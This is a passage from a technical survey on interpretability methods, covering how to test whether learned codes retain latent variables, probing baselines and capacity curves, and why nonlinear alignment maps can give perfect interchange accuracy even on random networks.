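The first term pulls the codes of the two views together. H is the entropy of the codes, which is highest when they fill the available space evenly, so the second term stops the encoder from giving every image the same code.

The entropy can't exceed 0 in this space, so the loss can't fall below 0. An encoder can reach 0 by replacing each content latent with

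P(C_i < c_i | c_1, …, c_{i−1}),

the probability of a smaller value given the content latents before it in the list. These probabilities fill the space evenly and don't involve style. Any other encoder with a loss of 0 must also give both views the same code. If one of its coordinates depended on a style latent at some point, then by smoothness it would do so throughout a small region, and some alterations in that region would change the code. So no coordinate can depend on style. The encoder can't have merged different content either, because a smooth map that turns the content's distribution into an even one must be invertible.

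The code is therefore an invertible function of the content, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. The function could mix the content latents or transform them nonlinearly, so even a perfect code could have a low MCC. For this reason, von Kügelgen and colleagues scored recovery with kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear decoder that can approximate any continuous function given enough data.

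### Simulated latents

In the first experiment, an invertible network turned five content latents and five style latents into observations, and a five-coordinate encoder learned from pairs of views. Because the network is invertible, each observation determines its style latents. The table gives R² on new samples for a linear probe and kernel regression.

| Chance that each style latent changes | Dependence among latents | Content, linear | Content, kernel | Style, linear | Style, kernel |
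|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | Within content and within style | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | The same, and style depends on content | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The content scores are as good as the theorem guarantees, and the linear content scores are better than it guarantees, because the theorem doesn't require a linear code. The style scores are more complicated.

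In the last row, the style latents are s = a + Bc + u, where u is noise independent of the content c. A decoder could still predict the Bc part from a code that contained only content. In the distributions that von Kügelgen and colleagues used, content contributes an average variance of 25 to each style latent, and the noise contributes 5. Content alone should therefore explain roughly 80 percent of the variance, which matches the decoders' score of 0.80. That score is compatible with a code that contains no information about style beyond what content predicts.

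But it doesn't prove that the code adds nothing, and the third row gives a reason to doubt that. Content and style are independent there, so a code containing only content would score 0 for style, and the 0.37 must come from style information that the encoder kept. The paper attributes this to spare capacity. When the content latents are correlated, three coordinates can hold almost all the information in the five latents, and training uses the remaining coordinates for style because this raises the entropy. The theorem rules this out for a perfectly trained encoder, so these encoders fell short of the optimum. The 0.07 in the first row also reflects a small amount of style information.

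Predicting u instead of s would be a cleaner test for the last row. Content carries no information about u, so any positive score on new samples would come from style information that the encoder had kept.

### Rendered objects

The same problem is harder to notice in images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes with seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a horse. They varied the object's position, rotation and hue, the background's hue, and the position and hue of a spotlight. They trained encoders with eight coordinates. In some runs, they made the second view by changing only chosen latents in the scene. The table shows results from these runs (accuracy for the object's class, kernel R² for the rest). The last row is a separate calculation of the scores possible from knowing only the class, based on the published sampling rules and assuming that the classes are equally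 common.

| Latents changed between views | Class | Background hue | Object hue | Spotlight position | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hues | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Positions | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Rotations | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Known class only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.28 |

As the theory predicts, the R² for background hue is 0.97 when hue is content and 0.00 when it is style, with the same images, architecture and decoder. Spotlight position follows the same pattern.

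When hues change, the code apparently contains nothing about the object's hue beyond what its class implies. Predicting hue from the code gives an R² of 0.30, while predicting it from class alone gives 0.31. Hue depends on class in this dataset (armadillos and horses, for instance, tend toward opposite ends of the scale).

The result for rotation is more surprising. Rotation is content when only hues or only positions change, so by the theorem the encoders should keep it. But they seem to have dropped it, since its scores of 0.30 and 0.29 are barely above the 0.28 from class alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect this happens because training compares each image with a limited number of others, and the encoder can tell those apart without using every content latent.

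With ordinary image alterations, the link between the objective and the code is even weaker. Crops and color changes don't alter an object's class, so class should always be content. But when the views differed only in small random crops, a probe identified the class 14 percent of the time, which is chance for seven classes, while background hue had an R² of 1.00. With color distortion alone, class accuracy was 42 percent. Only the combination of small crops and color distortion raised it to 100 percent. The less accurate encoders had probably found shortcuts, such as matching two crops by their background color.

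### Subtracting what known variables already predict

The calculation from class is a simple case of a general rule. Before crediting a code with information about a latent, the experimenter should find out how well other known variables predict it. *Conditional probing* (2021) does this with two probes. One receives the known variables B and a block of zeros, and the other receives B and the code. With Y as the latent, the difference in their performance estimates

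H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, code),

where each H is the uncertainty that remains for the chosen type of probe. Training one probe on B and another on the code, then subtracting their scores, is not equivalent. If B and the code each held a different half of the information, their separate scores could be equal, and the code would seem to add nothing.

A study of simulated nerve cells shows how large the baseline can be. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, three hidden quantities called gates (n, m and h) control how easily ions cross the cell's membrane. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained networks to predict a cell's electrical responses without giving them the gates, then tried to decode the gates from each network's internal state. With the voltage held fixed, a decoder for m had the following R².

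| Coordinates in the state | Voltage only | State only | State and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.650 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.922 | 0.994 |

The m gate settles within about half a millisecond at a level that depends on the voltage, so the voltage nearly determines it. The last column alone therefore makes the network's contribution look larger than it is. Adding the state raises the score from 0.976 to 0.992, which removes two-thirds of the remaining error.

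When the experimenter controlled the current instead, the network also had to predict the voltage. Decoding m from the three-coordinate state alone then gave an R² of 0.045. Adding the true voltage raised it to 0.894, but adding the network's predicted voltage raised it only to 0.410. The decoder's success therefore depended heavily on a measurement that the network didn't have during its prediction.

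Correlations among the gates can also make up for missing information. In one comparison, the state had only one coordinate. That coordinate and the voltage are two numbers, too few to specify three independent gates, but the average R² over the gates was still 0.937 because the gates didn't vary independently in the simulated recordings.

### Arguing that information is absent

A baseline corrects an inflated score, but it can't show whether a low score means the information is absent or "not usable" (*Probing Graph Representations*, 2023). Several kinds of evidence can suggest that it is absent, and one can prove it.

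One check is to run the same decoder on the raw input or an earlier layer. Computation can't create information about a latent, so if the decoder recovers the latent there, the information was available for the encoder to lose. In the runs where only hues changed, the object's height had an R² of 0.15 in the final code but 0.88 one layer earlier, where the network had 100 coordinates instead of eight. Rotation had an R² of about 0.7 in that earlier layer. The images therefore showed both latents clearly enough, and recovery fell in the last step.

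If the control also scores low, the low score is weak evidence about the encoder. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs of objects that a robot arm had moved, and the codes predicted the object's shape with an R² of at most 0.03. But the control, a network of the same design trained on the unaltered photographs with the correct answers, reached only 0.25 for shape. The low-resolution images may not show the shape well enough. For the object's position along the vertical axis, the control reached 1.00, so the codes' scores of 0.07 and 0.08 after training with crops are much better evidence that the encoder lost information.

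Even if the control succeeds, the encoder may have changed the format of the information instead of discarding it. In the small recurrent networks, for example, an ordinary probe could have read the tokens from the input but not from the state.

The score may also be low because the decoder was too small or had too little training data, which learning curves can help test. The experimenter trains the decoder on increasingly large samples, then repeats this with larger decoders. If the score is still rising, it is too early to conclude anything. If it has levelled off, more data probably won't help that type of decoder, but a different type might still succeed. In the extreme case of an encrypted latent, no information is lost, but every practical decoder without the key would stay at chance.

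A flat curve is most convincing when the code is short. If n codes are spread evenly over a unit cube in d dimensions, neighboring codes are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. Von Kügelgen and colleagues fitted their kernel regressions on 20,480 samples, which gives a distance of 0.007 in two dimensions, 0.29 in eight and 0.91 in 100. A simple lookup would therefore be enough for LeJEPA's two-coordinate robot-arm code. With 100 coordinates there are no close neighbors, so the decoder succeeds only if its assumptions about the function are right.

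The experimenter can also avoid decoders altogether and look for inputs that have different latents but the same code, which would prove a loss. Many such pairs can even measure it. If z_j and z_j′ are the latent's values for two inputs drawn at random from those that share a code, their expected squared difference is twice the variance that remains once the code is known. The ceiling on R² for any decoder then becomes

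1 − E[(z_j − z_j′)²] / (2 Var(z_j)).

The pairs must be random for this formula to work. Pairs chosen because their latents differ would exaggerate the loss.

An experimenter with a renderer doesn't need to search. They can hold the content fixed, change the style, and measure how far the code moves. In a trained network, the code nearly always moves a little, and even a small movement can carry information, as it did for the third token in the recurrent example. A claim that the code contains no information about style therefore needs a stated precision, such as the rounding error or the noise that later processing will add.

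*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give a transformer different hidden states, even at the last token alone. Its method recovers prompts exactly by working from left to right, trying every possible next token and keeping the one whose hidden state matches. A search for exact collisions will therefore find nothing, and in principle the activations contain everything that the prompt determines. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accordingly treats recovery as a problem with one correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently. However, the proof assumes exact real numbers, and actual activations have finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. For a language model, then, "missing" can usually only mean that a decoder with a given amount of compute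 can't read the latent at a given precision.

The training objective is the last source of evidence, and in theory the strongest, because it can show that the best code contains no style. But training may not find that code. The simulated encoders kept some style that they should have dropped, and the image encoders dropped rotation when they should have kept it. The argument also depends on the experimenter correctly describing what changes between views. Rotating an image by 90 degrees, for example, changes the object's position as well as its rotation. The argument is most useful together with the direct test, in which the experimenter changes the style in new scenes and checks that the codes hardly change.

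### Good reconstruction with the wrong latents

Accurate reconstruction is evidence that the encoder kept the information, as accurate repetition was for the recurrent networks. If a code is enough to rebuild the observation, it must contain every latent that the observation determines.

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, studied models that infer a few latents from recordings of neural activity and learn how those latents change over time. In one simulation, two latents produced ten noiseless measurements through an invertible function. As the experimenters increased the number of interventions in the training data, each of which set a latent directly, from none to about 600, recovery of the latents rose from near chance to near perfect. Reconstruction was near its ceiling even when recovery failed.

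Tolle and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is a poor guide to latent recovery, which is right if recovery means finding the individual latents and the rules they follow. But missing information can't explain the failures, except for the small details the reconstruction got wrong. The recovery score allowed only reordering, scaling and shifting, and it compared trajectories that the model had predicted from a starting point alone, so a model could fail by mixing the latents, encoding them on a curved scale or learning the wrong dynamics. The model's accuracy in predicting future measurements from that starting point was a better guide, and it followed latent recovery closely.

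Zang and colleagues found a similar gap between decoding a latent and learning its dynamics. In the fixed-voltage experiment, the decoder for m reached 0.992, but the rate of change that the network implied for m had an R² of only 0.27.

### Answers that no decoder could read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared several decoders on information that language models could evidently use. The study used function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its activations. Nadaf computed these vectors by subtracting the average activations for bare prompts from the average for prompts with worked examples, using 12 tasks and six models, for 72 combinations.

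For each combination, Nadaf also tried to read the correct answer from the activations for bare prompts, without adding the vector. The simplest decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer. The tuned lens first corrects the scale and offset of each coordinate. The third decoder was a two-layer neural network. The lenses counted as successful if the answer was among their top ten predictions more than 10 percent of the time. The neural network also had to beat a copy trained on shuffled answers by at least 5 percentage points.

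| Simplest decoder that could read the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Two-layer network | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The clearest nonlinear case was the task of giving a word's first letter. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, both lenses found the answer 8 percent of the time, while the two-layer network found it 91 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the shuffled copy.

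In the five combinations where every decoder failed, adding the function vector still produced the right answer 46 to 90 percent of the time. Nadaf concludes that some of these cases reflect "a genuine absence of decodable information", but concedes that a larger probe might succeed.

The evidence that the information is absent is weaker than that. Three of the five cases involve naming an object's color. The two-layer network had the right color among its top ten guesses more than 80 percent of the time, but so did the shuffled copy, because ten guesses cover most of the common colors. The test could hardly have detected color information even if the activations contained a lot of it. Another case is synonyms, for which the dataset has 88 words. The network trained on about 70 of them and had to choose from the model's entire vocabulary, so many of the correct answers probably never appeared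 in its training data. Learning curves would have revealed this problem, and scoring only the best guess would have made the color test more sensitive.

Successful steering doesn't prove that the answer was in the activations the decoders read, either. Nadaf added the vector at the last token, and the later layers could still attend to earlier tokens. They could therefore have worked out a capital from the country, the instruction and facts stored in their weights. But the model still had the information it needed, and its later layers produced the answer where three decoders had failed to read it.

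## Random networks that pass with a nonlinear alignment

When rotations and simple decoders fail, as they did on the small recurrent networks, an obvious next step for interventions is to replace the rotation in distributed alignment search with a more flexible, nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues did this and raised IIA to 100 percent, but they got the same score from language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A flexible enough map can therefore turn a low IIA into a perfect one even if the network has learned nothing.

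### Why an unrestricted map always works

An alignment map is an invertible function that the experimenter applies to a hidden state before swapping coordinates and reverses afterwards. Sutter and colleagues prove that some such map gives a perfect IIA for any network and any algorithm, under these conditions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as it is for texts and digital images.
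- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that makes the rest of the network give it.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables in its own coordinate, in the right order of layers, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and two hidden coordinates. The map gives each input's state an identifying number and writes it into both coordinates, so A becomes (0.1, 0.1) and B becomes (0.2, 0.2). Copying the first coordinate from B into A gives (0.2, 0.1). This pair identifies both the source, B, and the base, A, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap. No input produces (0.2, 0.1) without a swap, so the experimenter can choose the inverse map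 to send that pair to a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

The same construction works for every pair of inputs. There are only countably many mixed codes, while each answer has a continuous region of hidden states, so the map can send each mixed code to a different state.

The map in this proof already contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to give different inputs different hidden states and be able to produce each answer. A perfect IIA with an unrestricted map is therefore evidence that the hidden state contains information about the input, but not that the network computes anything the way the algorithm does.

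The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, because swapping an input's coordinates with its own leaves the network's answer unchanged. It therefore doesn't cover random networks. In experiments, however, the source and base are almost never identical, so a flexible map can produce correct answers that the network wouldn't give without a swap.

### Three kinds of map on the equality task

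Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best group to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in the original alignment search. The nonlinear map is a reversible network, or RevNet, which splits the hidden vector into halves a and b and computes

a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small neural networks. However complicated F and G are, subtracting G(a′) from b′ gives back b, and subtracting F(b) from a′ then gives back a. Stacking more of these layers makes the map more flexible.

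The 16-neuron network for hierarchical equality was retrained, and each map was fitted on 1.28 million swaps and tested on 10,000 new ones. With the linear map, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original study. With a ten-layer RevNet, the best of ten runs reached nearly perfect IIA at every layer.

The RevNet's success on new data means that the third layer still contains the two separate equalities, encoded nonlinearly, at least in the retrained networks. If that layer held only the final answer, no map could do better than 50 percent when swapping one equality, because the source's and base's final answers don't determine the correct output.

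The same kind of map also reached more than 80 percent on the first layer of untrained networks, in the best of five runs. Simpler maps did worse before training and improved as the network trained. A random layer can keep different inputs distinguishable without having learned to compare them, and the RevNet can then learn the comparison.

For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object instead of an equality, IIA stayed around 50 percent with every map. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same hidden state, so the information didn't seem to be missing. The RevNet could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99 percent accuracy but reached no more than 55 percent on the full training set, so it probably wasn't flexible enough to represent the map that the theorem guarantees.

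The distances between hidden states suggest why. In the third layer, the closest states were about 0.0003 apart when the inputs had the same two equalities and about 0.015 apart when they didn't. The network had squeezed together inputs that differed only in which objects they contained. So a low IIA can still be misleading after a nonlinear search, because the latent may be present at a scale too fine for the map to use.

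### Language models with random weights

The second task was the Mary and John task, where the latent is again whether the repeated name comes first or second. Sutter and colleagues counted only the two names as possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time.

The experiment used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smaller models never learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer RevNet map had nearly perfect IIA on it throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. The linear map came close only at the end, and its IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

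All these scores come from held-out sentences, so the maps hadn't just memorized the training examples. But the training and test sentences used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in each set, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still reached perfect IIA, and the linear map did reasonably well.

Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one even with a flexible map. (The paper's main text reports only that the map fails on new names, which is true of the random model but not the trained one.) The models probably differed because the map had learned separately how to make the random network produce each name, whereas the trained network has a general way of copying names that the map could use.

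The result is more reliable for some models than for others. In one of five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the model never learned the task. In another, the model learned the task but the search for an alignment failed. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they hadn't trained the alignment map for that model well enough. The loss often stayed flat for thousands of steps before dropping suddenly, so an experimenter who stopped early could wrongly conclude that no alignment existed.

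### A network trained to use a known algorithm

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task involves three comparisons, a, b and c, and the correct answer is "(a and b) or (b and c)". This is logically the same as "b and (a or c)", but the two formulas have different intermediate results. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate results in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to store the second formula's. They then tested both algorithms on both networks.

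| Formula the network was trained to use | Map | IIA for "(a and b) or (b and c)" | IIA for "b and (a or c)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Linear | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Nonlinear | about 1.00 | close to 1.00 |
| b and (a or c) | Linear | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |
| b and (a or c) | Nonlinear | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |

The linear map identifies the right algorithm in both cases, while both algorithms pass with the nonlinear map. This is good evidence that a flexible map can't rule out a wrong algorithm. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, because training put the variables in separate groups of neurons, where a linear map was certain to find them.

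Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and nonlinear maps the "non-linear representation dilemma". Linear maps miss codes such as those that store a sequence by magnitude. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists other candidates, including a spiral that represents the periodic table in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But maps flexible enough to find any such code can also find algorithms that the network doesn't use.

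### How much of the work a probe does

Researchers had already debated a similar question about probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed also testing a probe on a control task, which gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

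On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and had a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy, 97.3 percent, but a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have learned most parts of speech by recognizing individual words. ELMo's code still contained the information, but much of the probe's accuracy might have come from what the probe itself learned.

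The same subtraction is useful for alignment maps, with a wrong algorithm as the control. For the network trained to use "(a and b) or (b and c)", the difference is 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25 with the linear map and about 0 with the nonlinear one.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, instead build the limit into the definition of information. The experimenter chooses a family V of allowed predictors, and the usable information about a latent z in a code c is

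I_V(c → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | c).

H_V(z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve without the code, and H_V(z | c) is the lowest with the code. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors and z is Gaussian, H_V(z) − H_V(z | c) is −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits. The cubing encoder from the earlier example has a linear R² of 0.6, so it provides 0.66 bits about each latent. The lossy encoder provides 0.26 bits about its noisy latent. If V contains every possible predictor, the cubing encoder provides infinitely many bits about each latent, because the code determines the latent exactly, but the lossy encoder still provides 0.26 bits about its noisy latent.

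Computation can increase usable information even though it can't increase ordinary information. For example, taking the cube root of each coordinate of the cubing encoder's code adds no ordinary information about the latents, but it lets a linear predictor recover them exactly.

### A small capacity curve

Choosing a single family is somewhat arbitrary, so DCI-ES, the framework from Eastwood and colleagues, tests predictors of increasing capacity. The experimenter plots the lowest loss against capacity and measures the area A between this curve and the best loss that any tested predictor achieves. Explicitness is

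E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)],

where κ is capacity, ℓ_best is the best loss and ℓ_base is the loss from always guessing the same value. E is 1 if the simplest predictor is already as good as any other, 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best, and −1 if it stays at ℓ_base until the very end.

The following curves show the loss, 1 − R², for polynomials of degree 1 to 3, with degree as the capacity. They are calculated for three of the invented encoders and for the color of an Othello disc, which is the product of its owner, o, and the side to move, s.

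| Latent and code | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Any decoder | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁, rotating encoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disc color, from o and s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| z₁, cubing encoder | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.89 |
| z₂, lossy encoder | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |

For disc color, the loss falls from 1 to 0 between degrees 1 and 2, so A is the area of a triangle, ½. The denominator is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, so E is 0.5. Testing degrees up to 11 would have given the same code an E of 0.9. Explicitness values are therefore comparable only if the range of capacities is the same.

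The lossy encoder is missing most of the information, but its E is 1 because extra capacity doesn't help, so E has to be read together with informativeness, I. The cubing encoder is harder to interpret because its capacity curve is nearly flat. Even at degree 5 the loss falls only to 0.33, which looks much like the result for a code with missing information. A flat capacity curve, like a flat learning curve, is evidence only about the type of predictor used to draw it.

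### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. A probe's performance on new data gives only a lower bound on the information in the code, so a deliberately weak probe makes the estimate worse.

They also point out that if an encoder gives every sentence a different code, the code contains exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. We therefore can't tell what the encoder has learned from the total amount of information. In the LeJEPA simulations, for example, a linear probe could read the latents much more accurately from the code than from the raw observation, even though the code contained no more information.

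Each side is therefore right about a different question. An experimenter needs the strongest decoder available to find out whether a low score means that a latent is missing, because a weak one could miss it. Measuring what the encoder has achieved requires a limited decoder and a comparison with the raw input, because a powerful decoder could do the encoder's work. Neither result shows whether the network uses the latent. *Pareto Probing* (2020), also led by Pimentel, shows the trade-off by plotting each probe's accuracy against its complexity.

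### Probes that keep their form

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives one possible limit from a thought experiment about two language models whose scores match for every possible next word. Each model computes its scores as a linear function of its final hidden state. If the states span the whole space and the linear function ignores no direction, the two models' final states can differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Whether a latent counts as easy to read shouldn't depend on which of the two models an experimenter has.

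Lee and Kondor therefore require that changing the code in this way turns every probe in the family into another probe in the family. Linear probes satisfy this, but probes limited to a few coordinates don't, because a rotation can spread a latent over all the coordinates. To keep the probes simple, they also require that the family be a linear space described by a finite number of weights. They prove that the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to a fixed degree and the family that contains only zero.

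A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has 4,097 weights, while a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million. Lee and Kondor therefore use quadratic probes built from a few products of linear functions. On a task that involves agreement between two words, a probe with a single product had an AUROC 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear probes, depending on the size of the Pythia model. Reading the color of an Othello disc is another natural use for such a probe.

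The argument is weaker as a general rule. The proof about equivalent models covers only the final layer. An ordinary neural-network probe, such as a ReLU network with one hidden layer of fixed width, meets the stability requirement because it keeps its form under the same changes. Only the requirement that the family be a linear space rules it out. Polynomials can also read a simple one-to-one code badly, as the cubing encoder shows.

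### Replies to the theorem

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any program. Geiger and colleagues think alignment still has some value despite the theorem, because an experimenter can use even a contrived map to control the network's output, one variable at a time. They suggest that ruling out such maps would require something more than control, such as an independent account of what a network represents.

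They also write that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks. That was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the other searches usually succeeded. The failure on new names is a better reason to focus on generalization.

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", then checked every group of neurons. They used no rotation or nonlinear map, yet found perfect alignments for both algorithms they tested, each in several places.

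Another proposal, from *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is to take candidate algorithms from linguistic theory. This would rule out some implausible hypotheses, but a flexible map could still find a plausible algorithm in a network that doesn't use it.

The most direct follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear maps can go wrong too. It considers a network with two unrelated directions. One separates inputs by some property, such as the subject's gender, and the other controls an output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. An invertible linear map can connect them, so that a swap takes the difference between source and base along the first direction, multiplies it by a factor k, and adds the result along the second.

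k must be large enough to change the output when the source and base differ in the property, but small enough to leave it unchanged when they don't. Let 2δ be the smallest difference between the two groups along the first direction, and s the largest difference within a group. Let p be a push large enough to change every output, and g a push too small to change any. Then k works if 2δk ≥ p and sk < g. Such a k exists whenever g/s > p/(2δ), which is the condition in their theorem. A rotation is less likely to succeed because it can't amplify the difference. If the two directions are at right angles, the rotation passes on at most half of it.

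One test used Pythia-1B and a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates made the model appear to follow the rule. In a second test, the same kind of map found a variable in Llama-3.1-8B for carrying the one in two-digit addition, where rotations had failed. This variable is much more plausible than the invented grammar rule, but removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random subspaces left accuracy at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13, so the subspace found by the map may have a small role. The same information about carrying could also be used to change answers by amounts other than 10, and such changes have nothing to do with carrying.

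These swaps don't need a dormant pathway, since the model normally uses the direction that controls the output. The altered state can resemble one that other inputs produce, so a check for unnatural states may miss the problem, but plotting the two coordinates helped expose it. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the invented gender rule, all the original states lay where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that controlled the verb.
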